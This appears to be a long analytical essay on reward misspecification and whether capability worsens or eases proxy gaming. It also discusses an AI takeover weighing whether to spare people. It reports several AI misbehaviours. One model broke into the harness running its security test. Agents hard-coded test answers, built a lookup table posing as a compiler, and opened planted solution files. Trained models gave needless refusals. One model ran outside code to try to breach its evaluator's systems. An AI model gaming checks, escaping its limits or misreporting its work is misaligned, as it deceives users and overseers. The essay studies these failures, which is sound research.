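Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of everything. It can expect about 94% from fighting, so it would do better to accept any settlement that gives it more. People can expect just under 1% from fighting, so any settlement that leaves them between about 1% and 6% is better for both sides. If the AI becomes so strong that the damage and its risk of losing are each one in 10 billion, it would concede at most two parts in 10 billion. That might not be enough to preserve Earth, even by Greenblatt's estimate.

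A settlement also has to last. An AI that agrees to one while it is weak may have no reason to keep it once it is strong, unless the settlement includes something that stops the AI from breaking it.

Peaceful trade has a different limit. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively better at and trades for the rest, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

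The calculation compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land. Suppose people can use a megawatt of sunlight to make goods worth 1 unit to an AI, while the AI can make goods worth 100 units with it. The AI may gain by trading with people who already have the sunlight, but it gains far more by taking it.

The same problem arises in a peaceful market. The essay *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximize output, not what anyone gets paid. A worker can have a comparative advantage in something and still earn too little to live on. Horses are the usual example. They must have had a comparative advantage over engines in something, yet their numbers collapsed. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, reports that horses were one of the most common responses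 to his argument that human labour would keep its value.

People might do better than horses if they owned the machines, but ownership protects people only while the machines, or whoever controls them, respect it. Some buyers might also prefer human performers or companions, but then people survive because somebody values them, so the argument again depends on motive.

Greenblatt is more hopeful about trade with third parties. Advanced aliens, or other beings that care about humans, might offer an AI something in exchange for keeping people alive. In a later comment, he estimates a chance of about 75% that this would give the AI enough incentive, if the AI takes part in such trades and nobody offers more for some other outcome. Other commenters replied that whoever offers the most might want people frozen, copied or kept in a zoo. Human survival would then depend on the preferences of the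 AI's trading partners, which we know even less about than the preferences of AIs.

### Proxies that can be satisfied

The debate mostly assumes that an AI can always score higher on its proxy with more resources, which isn't true of the recommender whose credit for watch time is capped. A system that stops at "good enough" is called a satisficer.

Yudkowsky argues against relying on satisficers. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, its developer would regard it as a failure and build another. This argument is quite convincing, since developers choose what to build and are paid for systems that do more.

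He also claims that satisficing is unstable, because a satisficer could reach its target by building an AI that maximizes. This shows that a satisficer might build a maximizer, not that it would, since there are usually many less drastic ways to reach a modest target. But building one even once would be enough to defeat the purpose of satisficing.

Yudkowsky's example of tenacity is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a computer security test whose target had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the target and made it print the secret the model had to find. This shows that training on hard problems can produce a system that is resourceful in reaching its goal. But the goal was easy to satisfy, and the account ends when the model has the secret.

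If training gives an AI a hundred different goals, Yudkowsky expects that more energy will always serve at least one of them a little better, which is enough to make a Dyson sphere attractive. However, having many goals could also mean that the AI loses less by sparing people. Suppose that the open-ended goal accounts for only 1% of the value the AI could ever gain, that this share grows in proportion to its resources, and that the other goals need very little. By giving up a billionth of its resources, the AI would then lose only one part in 100 billion of that value.

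### Zero weight or almost zero

Both sides accept that an AI with exactly zero regard for people, and nothing to fear or gain from them, would not spare them just because doing so required few resources. They also largely agree that an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people, in a way people would want, could probably keep them alive if nothing else got in the way. They disagree about whether training is more likely to produce the first kind of AI or the second.

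These estimates can't settle the question, but they make it easier to test. Researchers could give a model tasks in which protecting something its instructions don't mention lowers its score by 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%. No such experiment could detect a weight of one in a billion, because random variation in the model's choices would hide it. But a model that reliably accepted a 0.1% loss would be accepting a proportional loss a million times larger than the one estimated for preserving Earth.

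That result would still not show why the model did it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, notes that AI systems learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. But a system can understand a value without caring about it, and it can behave well in training because it knows it is being trained. Researchers would learn more by testing the model in unfamiliar situations where it believed nobody was watching, and by examining its internal workings if they could. Repeating the tests as training continued would also help, since Habryka expects the motive to change as systems become more capable.

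Carlsmith also argues that researchers should learn from good behaviour as well as bad. If an AI's strange behaviour in a new situation is evidence that alignment is hard, then decent behaviour in a new situation is evidence that it is easier. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien long-term goal, although he warned that this could change fast. (He was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this.)

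He suggests another kind of protection that doesn't depend on the AI giving human welfare the right weight. A system could refuse certain actions, such as seizing power, whatever it might gain by them. How much it gave up by sparing people would then matter much less, though a capable system might look for a harmful plan that its refusals didn't cover.

The estimates are most useful when the share of resources an AI would devote to people is clearly larger or smaller than the share needed to preserve Earth. If it would devote a thousandth, it doesn't matter whether preserving Earth requires a billionth or a millionth. If it would devote nothing, even a billionth is too much. The exact requirement matters only if the AI would devote close to a billionth, and in that case the uncertainty about impatience and competition is far larger than the difference between a month's delay and a year's.

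Greenblatt revised his probabilities, while the estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing people hardly changed. Under Soares's post, he first put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and later lowered it to perhaps 20%. He then became somewhat less optimistic in comments on his own notes, and put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%.

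## Training experiments that raise capability under a flawed reward

Training experiments can test the relaxation and absorption views on working systems, though so far only on fairly modest ones. Researchers write a reward that is wrong in a known way, train systems of different capability on it, and score each system on both that reward (the proxy) and the outcome they wanted. Under the absorption view, the proxy score should rise with capability while the intended outcome stays flat or falls. Under the relaxation view, both should rise, even if the proxy rises faster.

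### Traffic, epidemics, insulin and an arcade game

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built an early systematic version of this test. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic that includes some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) in the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better observations.

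Under five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell abruptly, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these shifts *phase transitions*.

In one traffic environment, the agent controls cars joining a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks keep the cars stopped on the ramp. This raises average speed, because the cars already on the highway far outnumber the ones waiting, but it makes the average commute much longer.

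Grouping the nine rewards by the kind of flaw gives a pattern that fits the formal models.

| Flaw in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right attributes | 4 | 1 |
| A different set of attributes | 4 | 3 |
| Measures only part of the road network | 1 | 1 |

Attributes that the reward underweighted usually did reasonably well, while those it replaced or left out usually didn't. Nine cases are too few to establish this pattern, especially since Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves.

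The COVID environment supports both views, because greater capability eased the trade-off between the values in the reward but worsened an outcome the reward omitted. The agent sets the strictness of social distancing, and its reward covers public health and the economy but not political backlash. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Health and the economy therefore both gained, although they normally compete. Political backlash increased, since strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill.

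In the insulin environment, whether larger networks made the outcome worse depends on which patient they serve. They reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues measured the true reward by the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's plan still cost more overall, though a patient with good insurance might prefer it for its lower risk.

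Riverraid is the clearest case of joint production. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so both rewards rose. But some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of a level while the simulation keeps running. These agents survived without moving forward, so surviving longer no longer earned them points.

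Raising capability in other ways complicates the count of five in nine. In Riverraid, when the reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. Finer control in the traffic simulation and more testing in the COVID simulation both lowered the true reward while the proxy reward barely changed. The absorption view doesn't quite fit those two results, since there was hardly any gain for the stated objective to absorb. They look more like the inefficient systems that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worried about.

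A designer could not have spotted the bad rewards by checking whether they correlated with the true reward, because in most of the environments they did, even for fully trained agents. Detecting the damage afterwards was also hard. Pan and colleagues built three detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, and each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. This is a problem for a principal who plans to correct the proxy along the way, because a phase transition comes with little warning.

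### Optimizing against a learned reward

Developers of language models usually collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict those choices, rather than writing the reward by hand. They then train the language model, known as the *policy*, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy, and it is flawed because it learns from limited data.

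Measuring the flaw with human judges is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true measure of quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

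They optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n* has the policy write n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the original policy as d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The gold score, starting from zero, followed these curves:

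- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

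They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They compare this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

A larger proxy reward model made β smaller and the peak gold score higher. Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. So the more capable policy produced better answers without exploiting the proxy more.

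This counts against the absorption view and seems to conflict with the traffic and COVID results. The conflict may be partly because Gao and colleagues compared the two policies at equal distances from where they started, which holds the amount of optimization roughly constant. Pan and colleagues' larger networks could move further from the behaviour of the smaller ones. On this reading, the harm comes mainly from the extra optimization that size often brings, rather than from size itself. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, which they acknowledge is very few. They also warn against extrapolating to systems capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

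Newer training methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Its smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that larger ones learn a less crude version of what people prefer.

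The amount of preference data also limits how much a policy can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in their model the expected improvement in true reward can be no more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, restricts how far the policy may move. The second comes from the limited comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy cannot tell the rest apart, so it can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

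When data is the tighter limit, a stronger optimizer brings no further improvement. Doubling the improvement then requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score grew about as the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, although plain log M fitted nearly as well.

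The bound suggests that capability can't replace information about what people want. But it assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so learning about one reveals nothing about the rest. Real models generalize, and a capable one might infer a lot about new answers from a few comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models generally improved faster with more data, which is consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues also chose among answers that a fixed policy had already written, and left experiments that train the policy to future work.

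### Image questions at four model sizes

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment, which varies the reward and the model's size separately. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each question comes with an image, and the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers first trained every model on example answers to get a baseline, then used reinforcement learning with a flawed reward.

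The weaker reward, R1, depends on whether the question is risky and whether the model refuses, but not on what an answer contains. The better reward, R2, changes R1's scores, halves their influence, and adds credit for matching a reference answer. The credit is 3√c, where c is the share of the reference answer's distinct words that the model's answer also uses.

| Type of question | R1: refuse | R1: answer | R2: refuse | R2: answer |
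|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Both rewards also subtract 0.01 for every word, and make small adjustments for repetition and very short answers.

Under R1, answering a risky question scores 6 points less than refusing it, and refusing a harmless question scores 3 points less than answering it. A model that can't tell which kind it is facing therefore scores best on average by refusing whenever it thinks the chance of risk is above one in three. R1 also gives a 10-word reply to a harmless question 0.9 more than a 100-word reply, regardless of content. R2 can reverse the short reply's advantage. If the long reply uses half the reference answer's words and the short one uses a twentieth, the long reply comes out about 0.55 ahead.

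A much larger Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, judged the results. The *hacking rate* is the share of answers it classed as reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a stock phrase that ignores the image. The judge also scored, from 0 to 10, each trained model's answer and the baseline's answer to the same question. The *worse rate* is the share of questions on which the trained model scored lower than the baseline.

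| Parameters | Hacking rate, R1 | Hacking rate, R2 | Worse rate, R2 | Average change in score, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

These figures cover only questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky. Under R1, the average score changed by −0.98 for the smallest model and −0.64 for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, so training made even the largest model's answers worse on average. The largest model's worse rate was 54.9%, about twice the rate under R2. Yao and colleagues conclude that scale reduces hacking but does not eliminate it.

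Most of the reduction under R1 came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The further drop at 32 billion was only two or three answers on a 320-question test, which could easily be chance.

The two R1 figures for the largest model, 18.3% hacking and 54.9% worse, also imply that more than a third of its answers got worse without the judge classing them as hacking. The reward formula may explain this. A larger model is probably better at telling risky questions from harmless ones, which R1 rewards, so needless refusals become rarer. But R1 still gives no reward for the content of an answer and penalizes every word, and greater capability does not weaken those incentives.

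Yao and colleagues make a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning creates new failures instead of just leaving old ones in place. They look only at the questions where the reward scored the trained model's answer above the baseline's. Hacking was more common among these answers than overall, with both rewards and at both 2 and 32 billion parameters, so the answers scored as improvements were disproportionately bad ones. This doesn't show that the failures are new, since the baseline may have needlessly refused the same question. The drop in scores relative to the baseline is better evidence that training did harm.

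Increasing model size did not reliably help when the reward was extremely bad. A separate test used a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and deducted at least 1 point for most other responses. With the training algorithm DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With another algorithm, RLOO, it stayed at 67–68%, and the share of harmless questions that got worse answers rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

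### Putting both sides in the reward

R1 and R2 differ mainly in that only R2 covers the content of an answer, so comparing them shows what happens when designers add an omitted attribute to the reward. Under R2, the average change in quality was positive at every model size, while under R1 increasing the size never made it positive. However, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters under R1 cut the hacking rate by 24 points, more than the 17-point cut from switching the smallest model to R2.

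Yao and colleagues describe scale and better rewards as complementary because the two together worked better than either alone. That would also be true of partial substitutes, which seem to fit the hacking rates better. Switching to R2 cut the hacking rate by 17 points in the smallest model but only 6 in the largest, so repairing the reward helped less when the model was large.

Adding an attribute to the reward helps only if the reward measures it reasonably well. Yao and colleagues also tried a third reward that used keyword matching to give credit for mentioning things visible in the image. Its hacking rate was 2 to 3 points higher than R2's at every model size, since a model could earn the credit by listing objects. On questions about charts, they instead had a large model judge whether answers drew on the image, and the extra credit reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute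 the different result to the more reliable check, but the task also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check.

An older experiment rewarded two competing attributes, helpfulness and harmlessness, from the beginning. They conflict because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models at Anthropic with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They collected separate comparisons for each attribute and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two.

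Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, or only on harmlessness comparisons, did much worse than chance on the other kind. When trained on a mixture, larger reward models did better on both and were less sensitive to the proportions. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply the appropriate standard to each.

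If so, much of the conflict in the small models came from confusion rather than scarcity, and capability can remove confusion without a loss to either side. This seems to be the strongest case for the relaxation view. However, the improvement still depended on including both attributes in the training data. The average accuracy of larger models changed most steeply near the extremes, where one kind of comparison disappears from that data. A little data about the second attribute helped a large model a lot, but with none it did very badly. The formal models similarly distinguish a small weight from a weight of zero.

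Even when the reward included both helpfulness and harmlessness, a policy could fall short on one. Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user showed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is easier to learn than being useful, so training pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness lagged. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by training on a larger share of requests for help.

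Another of their results suggests that capability can ease a trade-off even when one side is left out of the objective. The reward did not include general ability on language tests, such as answering trivia or completing a story. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered this ability in small models, a loss that the researchers call an *alignment tax*. In the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it rose when the test gave no worked examples and stayed about the same when it gave a few. Programming ability followed the same pattern, although the human feedback contained hardly any code.

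So in the large models an attribute outside the objective improved, or at least did not get worse, presumably because following instructions well helps both. This is joint production again, as in Riverraid. The evidence is limited, though. Nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so small models were learning from text unlike their own, which may explain some of their losses. The improvement in programming was also modest, and giving the untrained model a few examples worked slightly better than training it.

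Whether the attributes compete therefore matters more than capability alone. Large models improved on attributes the reward left out when these supported the rewarded ones. When the attributes competed, as brevity and content do under R1, scale reduced the damage but reversed it only when the reward covered both.

### Bigger models with the same resources

None of these experiments raised capability by giving the system more resources. Pan and colleagues' larger networks controlled cars on the same roads and managed an epidemic in the same city as the smaller ones, and Yao and colleagues' larger models answered the same questions. The experiments mostly test more thorough optimization within a fixed set of possibilities, where the absorption view is likely to hold. When Pan and colleagues allowed finer control over the cars, new actions became possible and the true reward fell, but the system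 gained no resources.

One could test the relaxation view directly by doubling the number of hospital beds in the COVID city while keeping the network and the reward the same. The agent could use the extra beds to delay unpopular restrictions until people saw the need for them, or it could use them only to improve health and the economy. Repeating the test with a small positive weight on political cost would show whether that weight is enough to make the agent limit political cost when resources are plentiful.

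Effects of size are also hard to separate from effects of training. A larger network may learn more from the same number of steps, so an apparent effect of size may be an effect of further optimization. Gao and colleagues' comparison at equal distances handles this problem best, but it covers only two policy sizes. Yao and colleagues trained the baseline of their smallest model at lower numerical precision than the others, so that baseline differed in more than size.

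The environments in these experiments are also small and give an agent little chance to gather resources or interfere with its own evaluation. Each experiment replaces the principal with a formula, a gold model or a judge from the same family as the models it judges. If people value something that both the reward and this substitute leave out, the experiment would record no loss however much of it the system destroyed.

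## Benchmark comparisons of stronger and weaker released models

Researchers can also compare models that companies have already released, and programming is a convenient setting for this. Someone who asks an AI agent for a large program usually can't read all the code, so they rely on automated tests to check whether it works. When the agent can see and run those tests, passing them becomes its proxy for what the user wants. Researchers can withhold tests of other things the user wants, and the score on these held-out tests measures what the proxy omits.

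### Large programs

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programs to write. The smallest reads a common data format and takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version, while the largest is the core of an operating system and takes about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check features one at a time, and held-out tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test asks for all three in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, so a sound program passes both sets. The *reward hacking gap* is

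Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and an open-source tool that ran models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models passed more of the held-out tests, so the gap between their visible and held-out pass rates was smaller, though even the strongest had some gap.

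This result favours the relaxation view, since nearly all the benefit of using a stronger model went to requirements that the proxy left out. One reason is that the proxy has a ceiling. An agent that passes every visible test can't score higher, just as the recommender gets no credit for watch time beyond 8 units. Another reason is joint production, because code that handles combined queries correctly will normally handle the simple ones too.

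The trend is rough, however. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points, even though Opus 4.6 is not a weak model. Gaps were also larger for larger programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues explain that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of single-feature tests. Wang and Huang make a similar argument about agents with many tools.

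Most of the gap came from incomplete work rather than cheating. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces couldn't share information. Deliberate exploits were rare. In one, Codex was asked for a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run. It instead put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because its visible score was 44 points higher, even though its held-out score was 43 points lower.

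Zhao and colleagues also added combined features to the visible tests to improve the proxy. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that is a difference of only about three tests in a held-out set of 11. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. They suggest that better tests help an agent that could already do the work but lacked a signal, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

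Joint production can stop, as it did with a compiler that Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler got better at compiling valid programs but gained little ability to reject invalid ones. Its developers had tested it on more than 900 valid programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Of the held-out tests, 61 used invalid programs. The compiler failed only about 50 held-out tests in total, so it must have accepted most of those 61 programs.

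### Easy problems and hard problems

A gap between two test scores can come from either cheating or honest failure. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, looked for cheating directly, using a benchmark they first released in November 2025. They gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and left most of the test cases in a file the agents could read and edit. An agent could write the expected answers into its program or change the tests. AI judges and automatic checks flagged suspected cheating, and people reviewed the flagged cases.

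Of these problems, 145 are unambiguous. The other 9 are ambiguous because their tests reject some answers that the problem allows or contain cases that break its rules. On the unambiguous problems, Codex (with GPT-5) hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4) in 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI (with Gemini 2.5 Pro) in none. Claude Code also wrote many programs that worked on some inputs and guessed on the rest. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately.

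In a wider comparison that now includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gabor and colleagues found that hacking fell on both kinds of problem as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. They found no significant trend over time across all developers.

Gabor and colleagues measure capability by the share of these same problems that a model solves, which makes a falling trend in cheating more likely. Suppose a model never cheats on problems it can solve and cheats on 5% of the others. If it goes from solving 40% of the problems to solving 80%, its overall rate of cheating falls from 3% to 1%, although it is just as likely to cheat on a problem it can't solve. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that hacking has only moved to harder tasks, which a fixed benchmark doesn't contain.

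Experiments that vary the difficulty make this more plausible. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play text versions of three puzzles. The models could open files containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code, and software recorded whenever they did either. The researchers made the puzzles harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding puzzle more. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

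The same pattern appeared with newer models on programming tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted a folder of solutions and tests in 89 tasks and tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even after a general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities, the models opened the planted files more often on harder tasks. The paper measured difficulty by how long models took on average, and a longer task gives an agent more time to find the folder. That probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, since half of the first hacks came within the first quarter of a run.

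A stronger model may cheat less on a given task without cheating less in practice, because people tend to give better systems harder work. If the work gets harder as fast as the model improves, the model will get stuck about as often as before.

### When the score and the user's aim conflict

Agents can usually get full marks on EvilGenie's unambiguous problems by doing what the user wants, but on the ambiguous ones a correct program may still fail the tests. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems, compared with one of the 145 others. Nine problems is a small sample, but later models show an even larger contrast.

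In their study of programming tasks, Roth and colleagues also ran Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two older benchmarks. On EvilGenie, none of the four hacked more than 2% of the time. On ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the written instructions so that only a cheating program can pass, they hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. The hacking rate depended far more on whether the tests conflicted with the instructions than on which model was running.

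These high rates call for caution because agents on ImpossibleBench have no honest way to pass, and Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the recorded hacks correct a faulty test, which a user might welcome. The rates also vary greatly with the set-up. In an earlier run on the contest-programming part of ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conflict but includes an honest way to do the task. In one task, an agent builds a model to predict a number for each of many devices. Part of the number depends on measurements the agent can learn from, and part is a fixed quirk of the device. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can score well on that test by looking up each device's earlier values. The held-out test uses new devices, where this lookup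 doesn't help.

Seven agents took shortcuts like this in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.4% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference that could be chance. An instruction to avoid such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only about 6 percentage points. In the runs that both AI judges classed as hacking, six of the seven agents usually showed that they had recognized the problem, so ignorance was not the main cause. In Bai and colleagues' training experiments, larger models seemed to ease a conflict by understanding requests better, but better understanding can't help when an agent already understands the shortcut and takes it anyway.

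More data lowered the hack rate, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think larger datasets make the honest pattern easier to learn. The drop supports the relaxation view, because the agents were the same and only the amount of data changed. But the rate did not fall in the task with devices, where looking up old values remained the easiest way to get a high score.

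### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

The evaluation organization METR estimates an AI model's 50% *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. The model exploited bugs or used methods that the tasks disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

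The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the test suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

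Taken at face value, the top and bottom rows imply that the proxy overstates the length of task the model completes as intended by a factor of more than 20. The bottom row is closer to the score the model would get if nobody looked for cheating, and the top row is closer to what a user would get. Neither row shows what the model could have done, because it may have cheated on some tasks it could have completed honestly. The low figure can therefore reflect a choice of method as much as a lack of skill.

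METR did not find that greater capability caused the cheating. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far more capable than other leading models, and noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

### What developers train into their models

Released models differ in much more than capability. Their developers use different data and rewards, and put different amounts of work into discouraging cheating. For instance, Gabor and colleagues report that Anthropic's own tests for hacking flagged 14% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has presumably also tried to remove the hacking it measures, so the decline among its models may owe as much to that effort as to greater capability.

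AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from tests of computer hacking. The models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated system, and an AI monitor looked for actions outside the rules. The Decoder reports the rates for each model, over 475 runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
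|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI saw no clear trend in cheating with capability, and thinks that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect how often models cheat. The results are consistent with this, since all three OpenAI models cheated more often than either Anthropic model, but five models are too few to conclude much more.

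Harm can increase even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because a more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats. A configuration error had made one AISI test impossible to solve, and during that test a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed because those systems were well secured.

The text games show no simple relation between hacking and capability either. Roth and colleagues ranked 12 models on 21 games, recording how often each model hacked and how often it won the games in which it didn't hack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3% of those games and hacked in 9.5% of its series of games. GLM-5.1 won almost as many, 56.9%, but hacked in 25.9% of its series. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.3, and almost disappears without Gemma 4, the model with the fewest wins.

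Models also cheat in different ways. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 hacked almost entirely by finding out which test questions had been answered incorrectly and writing training examples to cover them. The GPT models hacked rarely, and mostly by repeating the same recipe with different random starting points and keeping the best result. Benchmarks that each check for only one of these tricks could therefore rank the same models quite differently. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on all three programming benchmarks, GLM-5.2 hacked the most when the trick was opening planted files, and the least on ImpossibleBench.

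### More search by the same model

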